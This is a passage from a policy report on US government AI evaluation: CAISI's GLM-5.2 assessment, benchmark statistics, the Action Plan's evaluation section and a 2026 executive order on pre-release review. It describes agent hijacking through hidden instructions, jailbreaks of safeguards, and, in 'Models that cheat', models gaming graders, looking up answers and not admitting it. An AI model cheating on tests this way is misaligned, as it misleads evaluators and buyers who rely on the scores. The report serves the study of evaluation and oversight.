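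CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 19 points on PortBench, where CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The gap may be wider on PortBench because GLM-5.2's training data included public test questions, but PortBench also uses a different kind of task, so the wider gap doesn't prove this.

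To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed item response theory from the design of school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. It then assumes that the chance of a correct answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of success. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks and charted them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher would therefore succeed about 91 percent of the time. This method lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests, though it reduces quite different skills to one number.

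On that scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A separate calculation for cyber skills put it level with Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but still well behind the best American models.

The security results were mixed. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to try to make the agent follow them. CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. It then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. The second experiment is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one route of attack.

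GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But it refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building working attacks but have no malicious framing. On sensitive biological questions, it complied more often and gave more detail than the American models. CAISI scored the biology answers only for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether they would have helped anyone make a weapon.

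In the safeguards comparison, the American models had their outer filters switched on, as they do for ordinary customers, while GLM-5.2 had none. The comparison fairly represents what happens when someone downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it at home, but it is weaker evidence about Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI did not test. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the trained refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

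The assessment is a fairly thorough evaluation of GLM-5.2, but it is not a certification. It has no pass mark and includes no recommendation on whether buyers should use the model. The government chose, ran and paid for the tests, and Z.ai faced no formal consequence.

### What the center publishes

CAISI has published no comparable report on an American model. It published a long evaluation of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, in September 2025, followed by other work on Chinese models. These reports include American models mainly for comparison. In late 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published only a handful.

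Part of the explanation is practical. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model and publish what it likes, with no agreement to honor and no future access to lose. An American developer that gives the center access to an unreleased model will expect it to protect trade secrets. Some findings would also be unwise to publish, such as a method that reliably gets weapons advice out of a popular chatbot. But this isn't the whole explanation, since the center could publish scores for American models after launch without revealing the method, as it did for the comparison models in the GLM-5.2 report.

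The center's mandate also favors work on foreign models, because two of its six tasks concern rivals' systems. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised CAISI for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones.

The same letter, which the Office of Senator Budd published on 30 June, called on the White House to let the center resume publication. Officials had told CAISI that month to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The GLM-5.2 report came out less than three weeks after the letter, so the pause either ended quickly or did not cover every Chinese model. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, was again reporting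 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. NIST did publish guidance on evaluation methods that month, but buyers can't learn from it how any particular model performed.

### Money, pay and turnover

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute, according to ABC News. The UK has far fewer leading AI companies to test.

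The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* offers another comparison. It proposes a new government-funded laboratory outside the ordinary civil service. Even a small prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it cites the Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. At the same cost per person, $10 million would pay for about 54 people. This is only a rough guide to what CAISI can afford, because it may borrow staff from the rest of NIST and must also pay for computing.

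More money alone would not solve the hiring problem. The federation reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times. Some also hold shares in AI companies, which complicates joining a government body that tests those companies' products.

The center has also struggled to keep a director. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, left in April 2026 after four days and was reportedly forced out. The next director, Chris Fall, approved the May agreements and resigned after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November the center still had no permanent director, and some of its officials were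 reporting informally to the White House.

### Goodwill or compulsion

Critics have good reason to think this arrangement is fragile. The center needs the continued cooperation of five companies, at least some of which could probably cover its entire annual budget at little expense relative to their size. A developer that disliked a finding could offer less time with its next model, or a version with more safeguards left on, and the center would have no legal recourse. Knowing this, staff may hesitate to write a harsh report, even if nobody asks them to soften it. The center also has to serve as industry's main contact in government and promote American technology abroad, so a damaging result for an American company would be awkward for its other work.

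Political control is a second source of pressure. ABC News reports that some critics fear officials could alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the industry. Others think that moving closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could be right. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support, which suggests that at least one developer doesn't see it as a threat, though that may not reassure skeptics.

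Defenders of voluntary testing can point out that developers have given the center unreleased models, often with safeguards removed, and have let experts from security agencies examine them, though no law requires them to. This kind of cooperation is hard to secure by law. A statute can require a company to provide a model, but testers also need engineers who will explain how it works, fix a broken connection quickly and mention odd behavior they have noticed. A company under compulsion might do only what the law required and have its lawyers check every answer. NIST also says it drafted the agreements so that they could be adapted quickly as AI advances, whereas Congress would have to amend a law.

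Senator Budd's office says partnership with the leading developers has made NIST's experts a trusted resource. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right place in government to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis". Its members would bear the costs of compulsory testing, so they have an interest in keeping it voluntary.

The defenders have a better argument from recent history. Biden's compulsory reporting duty lost its basis when Trump revoked the executive order behind it, while the voluntary agreements survived the change of president and the number of companies has since risen from two to five. But this shows the weakness of executive orders more than of compulsion, since a duty written into law would have been much harder to remove. Congress has never required developers to submit their models for testing before release, so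 there is no American record of compulsory testing to compare with the voluntary one.

OSHA's laboratory program suggests that testing can combine legal requirements with voluntary cooperation. A fan maker cooperates willingly with its chosen laboratory because its customers need approved equipment. A similar rule for AI could require a test before certain uses and leave the technical details to agreements between developers and the center. That would weaken a developer's threat to withdraw. It would also require a far larger center, or private laboratories to share the work, because having to test every important model would soon overwhelm the staff that $10 million a year can support.

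So far, the evidence for voluntary testing is mostly about access. Forty evaluations show that companies let the government test their models, but not how often testers found serious problems or how often developers fixed them before launch. NIST could publish those two numbers without naming companies or revealing test questions.

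## The evaluation ecosystem in the 2025 AI Action Plan

The federal center tests a small number of advanced models, mainly for risks to national security. Most people who rely on AI need other evidence. A hospital choosing software to summarize patients' notes needs to know whether the product will work on its own records. The Trump administration addressed this wider need in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". The section has three introductory sentences and five recommended actions in AGORA's archived copy of the text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

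### The five actions and what came of them

The first action was for NIST, including CAISI, to publish guidelines and resources that help federal agencies run their own evaluations. NIST has responded with a series of drafts. In January 2026 it released one on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes this draft as voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff at any organization that evaluates AI, including private evaluators, and not specifically for agencies. The TEVV-Athlon draft followed in August, with comments open until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In November NIST published a draft on measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know, with comments open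 until 22 February 2027.

The second action was to support the science of measuring AI, with NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other science agencies leading the work. NIST has delivered the most. Between November 2025 and March 2026, it published work on statistics, monitoring and models that cheat on tests. In July 2026, it started a program that tests models on data hidden from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that researchers can contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them, and that developers can submit models for testing.

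Third, CAISI was to hold meetings at least twice a year at which agencies and researchers would share what they had learned about building evaluations. There is little public sign of these meetings. The center's news summaries, published by NIST, do not mention such a series, though agencies could have met without announcing it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes three CAISI workshops for agency staff, outside experts and consortium members, but CAISI held them in April and May 2025, before the Action Plan existed.

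The fourth action was for the Energy Department and NSF to invest in testbeds, which are secure, realistic settings for trying out AI systems. NSF has funded testbeds for agriculture, transportation, disaster response and wireless systems, according to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The review mentions no comparable testbeds from the Energy Department. The Action Plan describes the testbeds as places where researchers can prototype systems and bring them to market, which would help developers at least as much as evaluators.

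The last action was for the Commerce Department to convene the NIST consortium, which NIST relaunched in May 2026, ten months after the Action Plan.

This record resembles that of the Action Plan as a whole. The Wilson Center found that, by 27 August 2026, seven of the plan's 103 recommendations had produced a completed public output, agencies had partly implemented 54, and nine were in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public sources. Results were strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document.

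### What the section leaves out

The section does not propose accrediting evaluators. A warehouse owner can check a federal list of electrical laboratories, but a buyer who receives a report from an unfamiliar AI testing company would still have no such list. The section also does not require any developer to undergo an evaluation. Its only explicit call for investment is for the testbeds, so it includes no grants, loans or contracts for companies that want to sell assurance. The words "independent" and "audit" do not appear in it.

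Elsewhere, the Action Plan uses the phrase "AI Assurance" only in a passage on secure AI, which recommends a standard for the intelligence agencies.

Some early readers read more into the section than its text supports. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compared the proposed ecosystem to "something akin to FDA approvals", although none of the five actions would let anyone keep a model off the market, as the Food and Drug Administration can with a drug. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, discussed the section under the heading "An Independent Assurance Ecosystem", which fits the group's own goals better than the White House's proposal.

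Elsewhere, to reduce the risk of engineered pathogens, the Action Plan recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen their orders and customers. It calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It does not explain why self-declaration is too weak for DNA suppliers but acceptable for AI developers.

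The section suggests that regulators should, "over time", explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, which is the closest it comes to a duty. At least one regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), now has a framework that could work this way. The OCC supervises national banks, and it has created a framework for examiners to assess banks' use of AI in areas such as lending and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). Its components include testing, vendor risk, internal audit and "independent challenge". A bank that expects questions from an examiner has a reason to ask its AI supplier for evidence, although the supplier could provide it without hiring anyone from outside.

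### What a benchmark score means

When an evaluator reports that a model scored 84 percent, the figure could mean either how well the model did on a particular set of test items or how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions that could be asked. NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 report, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The hospital needs to know the generalized accuracy, because its staff will never type in the benchmark's exact questions.

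The two estimates may be the same number, but generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the evaluator must allow for luck in which questions ended up in the test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of 800-3, explains that two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often calculate the margin by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST considers this formula valid for generalized accuracy, though repeating each question several times gives a more precise answer. For benchmark accuracy, the formula makes the margin too wide.

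NIST's preferred alternative is a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that other fields have used for years. It estimates the models' ability and the questions' difficulty together, much like the method CAISI later used to rank GLM-5.2. NIST tried it on results from 22 models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it gave narrower margins of error than the usual calculation. But it requires more assumptions, and an evaluator can check only some of them.

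The method also found patterns that averages hide. A set of models averaged about 83 percent on two of the tasks, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether logical arguments were valid. When the models repeated the same question, their results were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic questions. That difference matters to a buyer who needs the same answer every time. On GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

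### Illustration: 80 percent against 84 percent

Suppose an agency is choosing between two models. An evaluator gives each a separate set of 200 independent questions of the same kind. Model A gets 80 percent right and Model B gets 84 percent. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is standard. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance if the evaluator repeated the exercise with new questions, is:

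√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

The gap of 4 points is barely larger than its standard error. The 95 percent confidence interval ranges from Model B being about 3.5 points worse to about 11.5 points better. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 30 percent of the time. The test therefore does not show which model is better, and an agency that paid extra for Model B on this evidence would risk getting no improvement.

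More questions would narrow the interval, but with the same two scores, it would exclude zero only once each model had answered a little over 700. The evaluator could also give both models the same 200 questions, so that neither gets an easier set. Suppose Model B got 12 questions right that Model A got wrong, Model A got four right that Model B got wrong, and the models had the same result on every other question. The gap would still be 4 points, but its standard error would fall to about 2 points, making it considerably better evidence, though not conclusive.

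The calculation requires no advanced mathematics, but a buyer cannot do it from a sales brochure that gives the two scores without the number of questions.

### Models that cheat

The calculation assumes that every correct answer reflects the skill being tested. This assumption is less reliable now that evaluators test agents, which can write code and sometimes use the internet. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI blog post from late 2025, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has set it up. Their definition does not depend on whether the model knew it was breaking a rule, because only the evaluator's intent matters for a test's validity.

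CAISI built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations and found two types of cheating. In the first, "solution contamination", the model finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked. Some models searched the web for walkthroughs of hacking puzzles, and others downloaded a newer version of a program that already contained the fix. In the second, "grader gaming", the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. Models told to exploit a specific flaw in a server sometimes flooded the server until it crashed, and the scoring program counted that as a success.

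The rates were mostly low. Successful cheating appeared in at least 0.3 percent of the records for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software faults, at least 0.1 percent of the records involved contamination and at least 0.2 percent involved grader gaming. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which contains the server tasks, the rate was 4.8 percent, larger than the gap between the two models in the illustration. If two models were equally skilled and only one cheated at that rate, it could score higher, which would penalize the model that followed the instructions.

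These figures are lower bounds, and other evaluators have found much larger effects. According to NIST, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15 percent when the company blocked the site hosting many of the benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models versions of common tests that they could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable ones generally cheated more. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that every model it tested for this behavior tried to cheat, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to CyberScoop, the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

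CAISI advises evaluators to read transcripts with the help of an AI tool, close loopholes and state the rules in the task, and agree on which tools a model may use in each benchmark. This takes time and skilled staff. A client comparing quotes from two evaluators will probably not be able to tell whether either of them does it.

### Monitoring after release

A test before release also cannot show how a system will behave once thousands of people use it. NIST AI 800-4, the monitoring report by Rao and colleagues, sorts the work of finding out into six kinds:

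- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, such as whether the service stays available;
- human factors, or how people and the system affect one another;
- security against attack and misuse;
- compliance with laws and policies;
- large-scale effects on people's lives.

For the hospital that uses AI to summarize notes, the first kind might mean checking a sample of summaries each month for new errors, and the third might mean asking whether doctors have stopped reading the original notes.

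CAISI's report drew on 87 papers and three workshops. The largest workshop, held for the NIST consortium, had 157 participants, about 39 of whom described themselves as third-party evaluators. The report is therefore one of the few public sources on what the consortium's members think. It quotes them anonymously and from notes, so it is better evidence of which problems practitioners complain about than of how common those problems are. Four of its eight authors had left NIST by the time it was published.

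Many of the participants' complaints were about missing infrastructure. They reported "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against" and did not always know what to measure. One asked whether commercial monitoring tools existed and whether anyone had assessed them. Another said that third-party evaluations were "often one-off events". Participants also described problems that better science would not solve. Monitoring is expensive, companies have little reason to report incidents, and customers may not pay extra for a monitoring feature. One participant said that developers and deployers lack requirements or incentives of any kind to worry about harm to other people.

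### The government as a customer

The federal government could supply some of that incentive by asking AI sellers for independent test reports. The Action Plan instead recommends that agencies contract only with developers of leading language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", but it does not specify who would check this.

The main effort to bring evaluation into purchasing is a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides central purchasing for other agencies. The memorandum, announced on 18 March 2026, covers USAi, a GSA platform where federal employees can use models from several companies and, as GSA put it at the launch, find solutions "prior to making procurement decisions". Under the memorandum, CAISI supplies tools and advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks and on testing models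 in employees' real work. GSA also promised guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) ties the work directly to the Action Plan and says it will include measuring a system's performance after agencies start using it.

This should make agencies better buyers. A department with a good checklist might notice that a vendor's 4-point lead rests on 200 questions. But the government would be doing the testing itself, as a second-party check, so this does not create agency demand for private evaluators. Neither agency's announcement mentions requiring vendors to provide an outside report.

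It is also unclear how much test results affect what agencies buy. The Wilson Center found no public record of agencies using CAISI's evaluations in purchasing decisions. It also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, shows how the government can obtain a private evaluator's work without paying for it. Experts wrote its 600 questions, and Scale ran about 30 models on them; the best got roughly two-thirds right. The government chose the subject, but Scale did the work under a CRADA, so the center could not pay for it. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again across any domains that they care about". A large company may be able to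 treat unpaid work as an investment in future contracts, but a five-person evaluator probably can't.

### Whether measurement or demand comes first

The administration is in effect improving the tests first and leaving a market to form later, and there is a reasonable case for that order. LawAI, a legal research group that welcomed the evaluations section, describes the science of evaluating AI capabilities as "still in its infancy", and NIST's publications largely support this. If Congress required every leading model to pass an outside test tomorrow, some developers would buy scores too imprecise to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one, and others would buy passes that their models had earned by looking up the answers. Developers would also have an obvious incentive to train their models on the required test. Once a weak test was written into law, the companies that had learned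 to pass it would have a reason to oppose changing it.

The opposing argument is that evaluators need paying customers before they can become good at the work. Much of what the field knows about cheating came from organizations that were already running many evaluations, including CAISI, Scale AI and METR, a nonprofit evaluator. An evaluator with steady income could hire people to read transcripts and maintain private test questions, work that one living from contract to contract would have to leave to others. On this view, waiting for the science to mature before creating demand could take a very long time, because the models keep changing.

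The evidence does not support the strongest version of this second argument, that no market forms without a mandate. Rao and colleagues describe a rapidly growing market for tools that monitor AI systems, even though no general federal rule requires companies to buy them. Companies buy these tools largely to protect themselves. A bank will pay to learn that its chatbot is failing, because failures annoy its customers. It has much less reason to pay for a study of whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon, since the bank would bear almost none of the harm. Voluntary demand is therefore likely to be weakest for evaluations of the most serious risks to the public.

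The case for developing measurements before setting requirements is also much stronger for performance thresholds than for audits. Nobody can yet say with confidence what score on a biology benchmark makes a model too dangerous to release. An auditor does not need to know that score to check whether a developer reported how many questions its tests contained and whether it read the transcripts for cheating. A government could require such checks now and add performance thresholds when the measurements are good enough. Britain has tried to develop its assurance industry while the science is still unsettled. The Action Plan, by contrast, sets no condition for moving from research to requirements, so even complete success at NIST would not alone create customers for evaluators.

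## The June 2026 executive order and testing before release

The Action Plan gave no agency a say in when a developer could release a model. In the summer of 2026 the White House began to seek a say in release timing, while maintaining that participation was voluntary. The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities the company had announced in April. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

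### What the order provides

The order applies to any "covered frontier model" but does not define the term. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. Because only hacking ability counts, a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon would fall outside the order if it were mediocre at breaking into computers.

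The order also gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

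Because the threshold is secret, a developer cannot be sure whether its model is covered without asking.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give the partners the model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might wait well past October. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government only two days would still be within the order's terms.

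The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. NIST has only this consulting role, although its testing center already had agreements with five leading developers. The order separately required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, since named GOLD EAGLE, where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

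Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that the order could not lawfully have created one anyway, since it cites no statute that would allow it. A voluntary design may leave gaps in coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, that agencies might define covered models too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

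### Two releases in June

The government intervened in two releases before the framework was ready. The first was Anthropic's Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards for public use, which launched on 9 June, a week after the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using the model. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the department cited reports that users could override the safeguards and generate cyber threats. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled access, and both Fable and Mythos were unavailable to the public until 1 July.

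There appears to have been no formal test before the directive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the directive to Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and says the government had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules "a strained fit". The government could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025. A court might have sided with Anthropic, but the company could not have obtained a ruling in 90 minutes.

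In the second case, OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, which draws on Politico's reporting, OpenAI limited the release at the White House's request and consulted the White House offices for science policy and cybersecurity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default", though it considered cooperation the best route to a wider release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

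### The framework nobody outside can read

On 4 August, officials met companies in Washington to go over the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had no plans to publish the framework and that only selected companies would know the details. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

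Supporters of secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

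Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In mid-September the nonprofit narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement about the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. The press reported its letter, dated 30 October, in early November.

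The letter came with an index of what the government was withholding, 30 records with a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the contents:

| Withheld records | Pages | Date |
|---|---:|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

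The earliest message in the index about trusted partners is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the date on the framework. The government was therefore clearing recipients before it had finished the rules for doing so, and it was still clearing them in mid-September. The only record the government identified on its legal authority was the draft order. It may have other legal advice that fell outside the narrowed request, but nothing in the index refers to a statute.

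The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. It said the draft order was protected because it involved internal deliberations and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

### Moving the center's officials

The testing center, by then called CAISSI, has a role in the framework that officials have not explained. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. A White House official said coordination problems with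 the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

That is a sensible reason if the tests are meant to influence releases, since a finding that reaches the White House after a launch is of little use. But Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that OpenAI consulted when it limited GPT-5.6. Under the plan, the evaluators who judge how dangerous a model is would report to the officials who decide what to ask of its developer. An official who wanted to delay one company's model, or speed up another's, could influence the evidence. Nobody has reported this happening, and outsiders would find it hard to detect with the results kept secret.

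### The de facto licensing argument

Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government now licenses AI models in all but name. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, applies the phrase "de facto" licensing to the whole arrangement. Conner had set out the reasoning earlier in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It runs roughly as follows:

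1. A government is in effect licensing models if it determines the standards they must meet, who may have them early and when companies may release them to the public.
2. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models less than two weeks after the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.
3. OpenAI saw this happen and, two weeks later, limited GPT-5.6 when the government asked.
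4. OpenAI's wider launch followed a green light from the administration.
5. A company that expects punishment for refusing a request is not free to refuse it, so the framework is voluntary in name only.

Conner does not claim that any one of these steps creates a licensing system, only that together they amount to one.

The administration replies first that the order explicitly disclaims licensing. The White House has also denied in a social media post that it conducts oversight of AI models, calling such oversight "government overreach" that would chill free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. This is a fair account of the order, but it does not explain the green light for GPT-5.6 or why a company would need one.

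Conner's account of events is well supported, and OpenAI has confirmed that it limited the launch because the government asked. The evidence about OpenAI's motive for agreeing is weaker. The Center for American Progress calls it "certain" that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment. That is very likely, but OpenAI also had government contracts to protect and might have agreed anyway.

The definition in the first step is the most debatable. An ordinary licensing law makes it illegal to release a product without a license, but a developer that ignored this framework would break no rule in the order and could challenge any retaliatory export controls in court. That difference may not help developers much. Testing laboratories that want OSHA's recognition can read the criteria, and OSHA must offer them a hearing before revoking it. AI developers face some of the pressure of a license without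 those protections, which is why Transformer calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime.

Critics also fear favoritism. In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the R Street Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank, quotes its fellow Adam Thierer, who thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The Center for American Progress imagines the government naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. The same article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it. It proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

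The argument describes the summer of 2026 well. It is less reliable as a description of the framework, because both of its main examples came before the framework was finished and no critic has been able to read it.

### What a secret test can assure

The test results are mainly for the government. For example, if a new model easily breaks into a common type of server, CISA can tell agencies to fix their servers before criminals get a similar tool. The order also lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Trusted partners get early access to the model, but the order does not entitle them to the test results.

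Everyone else gets almost no information from the testing. The order names rural hospitals among the organizations that should get better access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If a hospital were offered such a model, its managers could infer from the word "covered" that the model is unusually good at hacking, which is closer to a warning than an endorsement. They would not learn what the threshold was, how long the government had tested the model or whether it had found anything wrong. Even published results would not show whether the model summarizes patients' notes correctly.

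The order calls for a benchmark of capabilities, but the complaint about Fable 5 was that its safeguards failed. Fable and Mythos were essentially the same model, so a test of hacking ability alone would probably give them similar scores and show little about whether Fable was safe to sell. The framework may include tests of safeguards, but the order does not require them.

Some secrecy is justified, partly because a developer that had seen the questions could train its model to fail them and stay below the threshold. But Chilson's distinction is a good one. The government could disclose which models it has reviewed, how long each review took, and what it does when a model exceeds the threshold, without revealing the questions. That would at least let a buyer or a member of Congress tell a thorough review from a cursory one.

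### Where private evaluators fit

The order gives private evaluators no role. Government staff design the benchmark, and the NSA's director interprets the results. The order also asks officials to look for grant money for applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, and it invites industry into the clearinghouse. Private security firms may find work there, but they would be using AI to check software rather than evaluating AI.

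An evaluator might be able to become a trusted partner, since the order does not rule it out. But the order presents partners as a way to protect infrastructure, and the government says their names came from customer lists, which suggests that most are companies planning to use the models. Outsiders cannot check whether the framework limits early access to cleared partners. If it does, an evaluator might now need the government's permission as well as the developer's to test an unreleased model.

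The government has already tried to control when another outside tester gets access. In September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British government's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. The administration later dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A private evaluator would have had much less leverage than an allied government.

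The Daily Signal reports that the administration has also considered extending the framework to open models. Outside testing before release would be especially valuable for open models because no export directive could recall them afterwards.

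## The White House accord of September 2026 and its outside auditors

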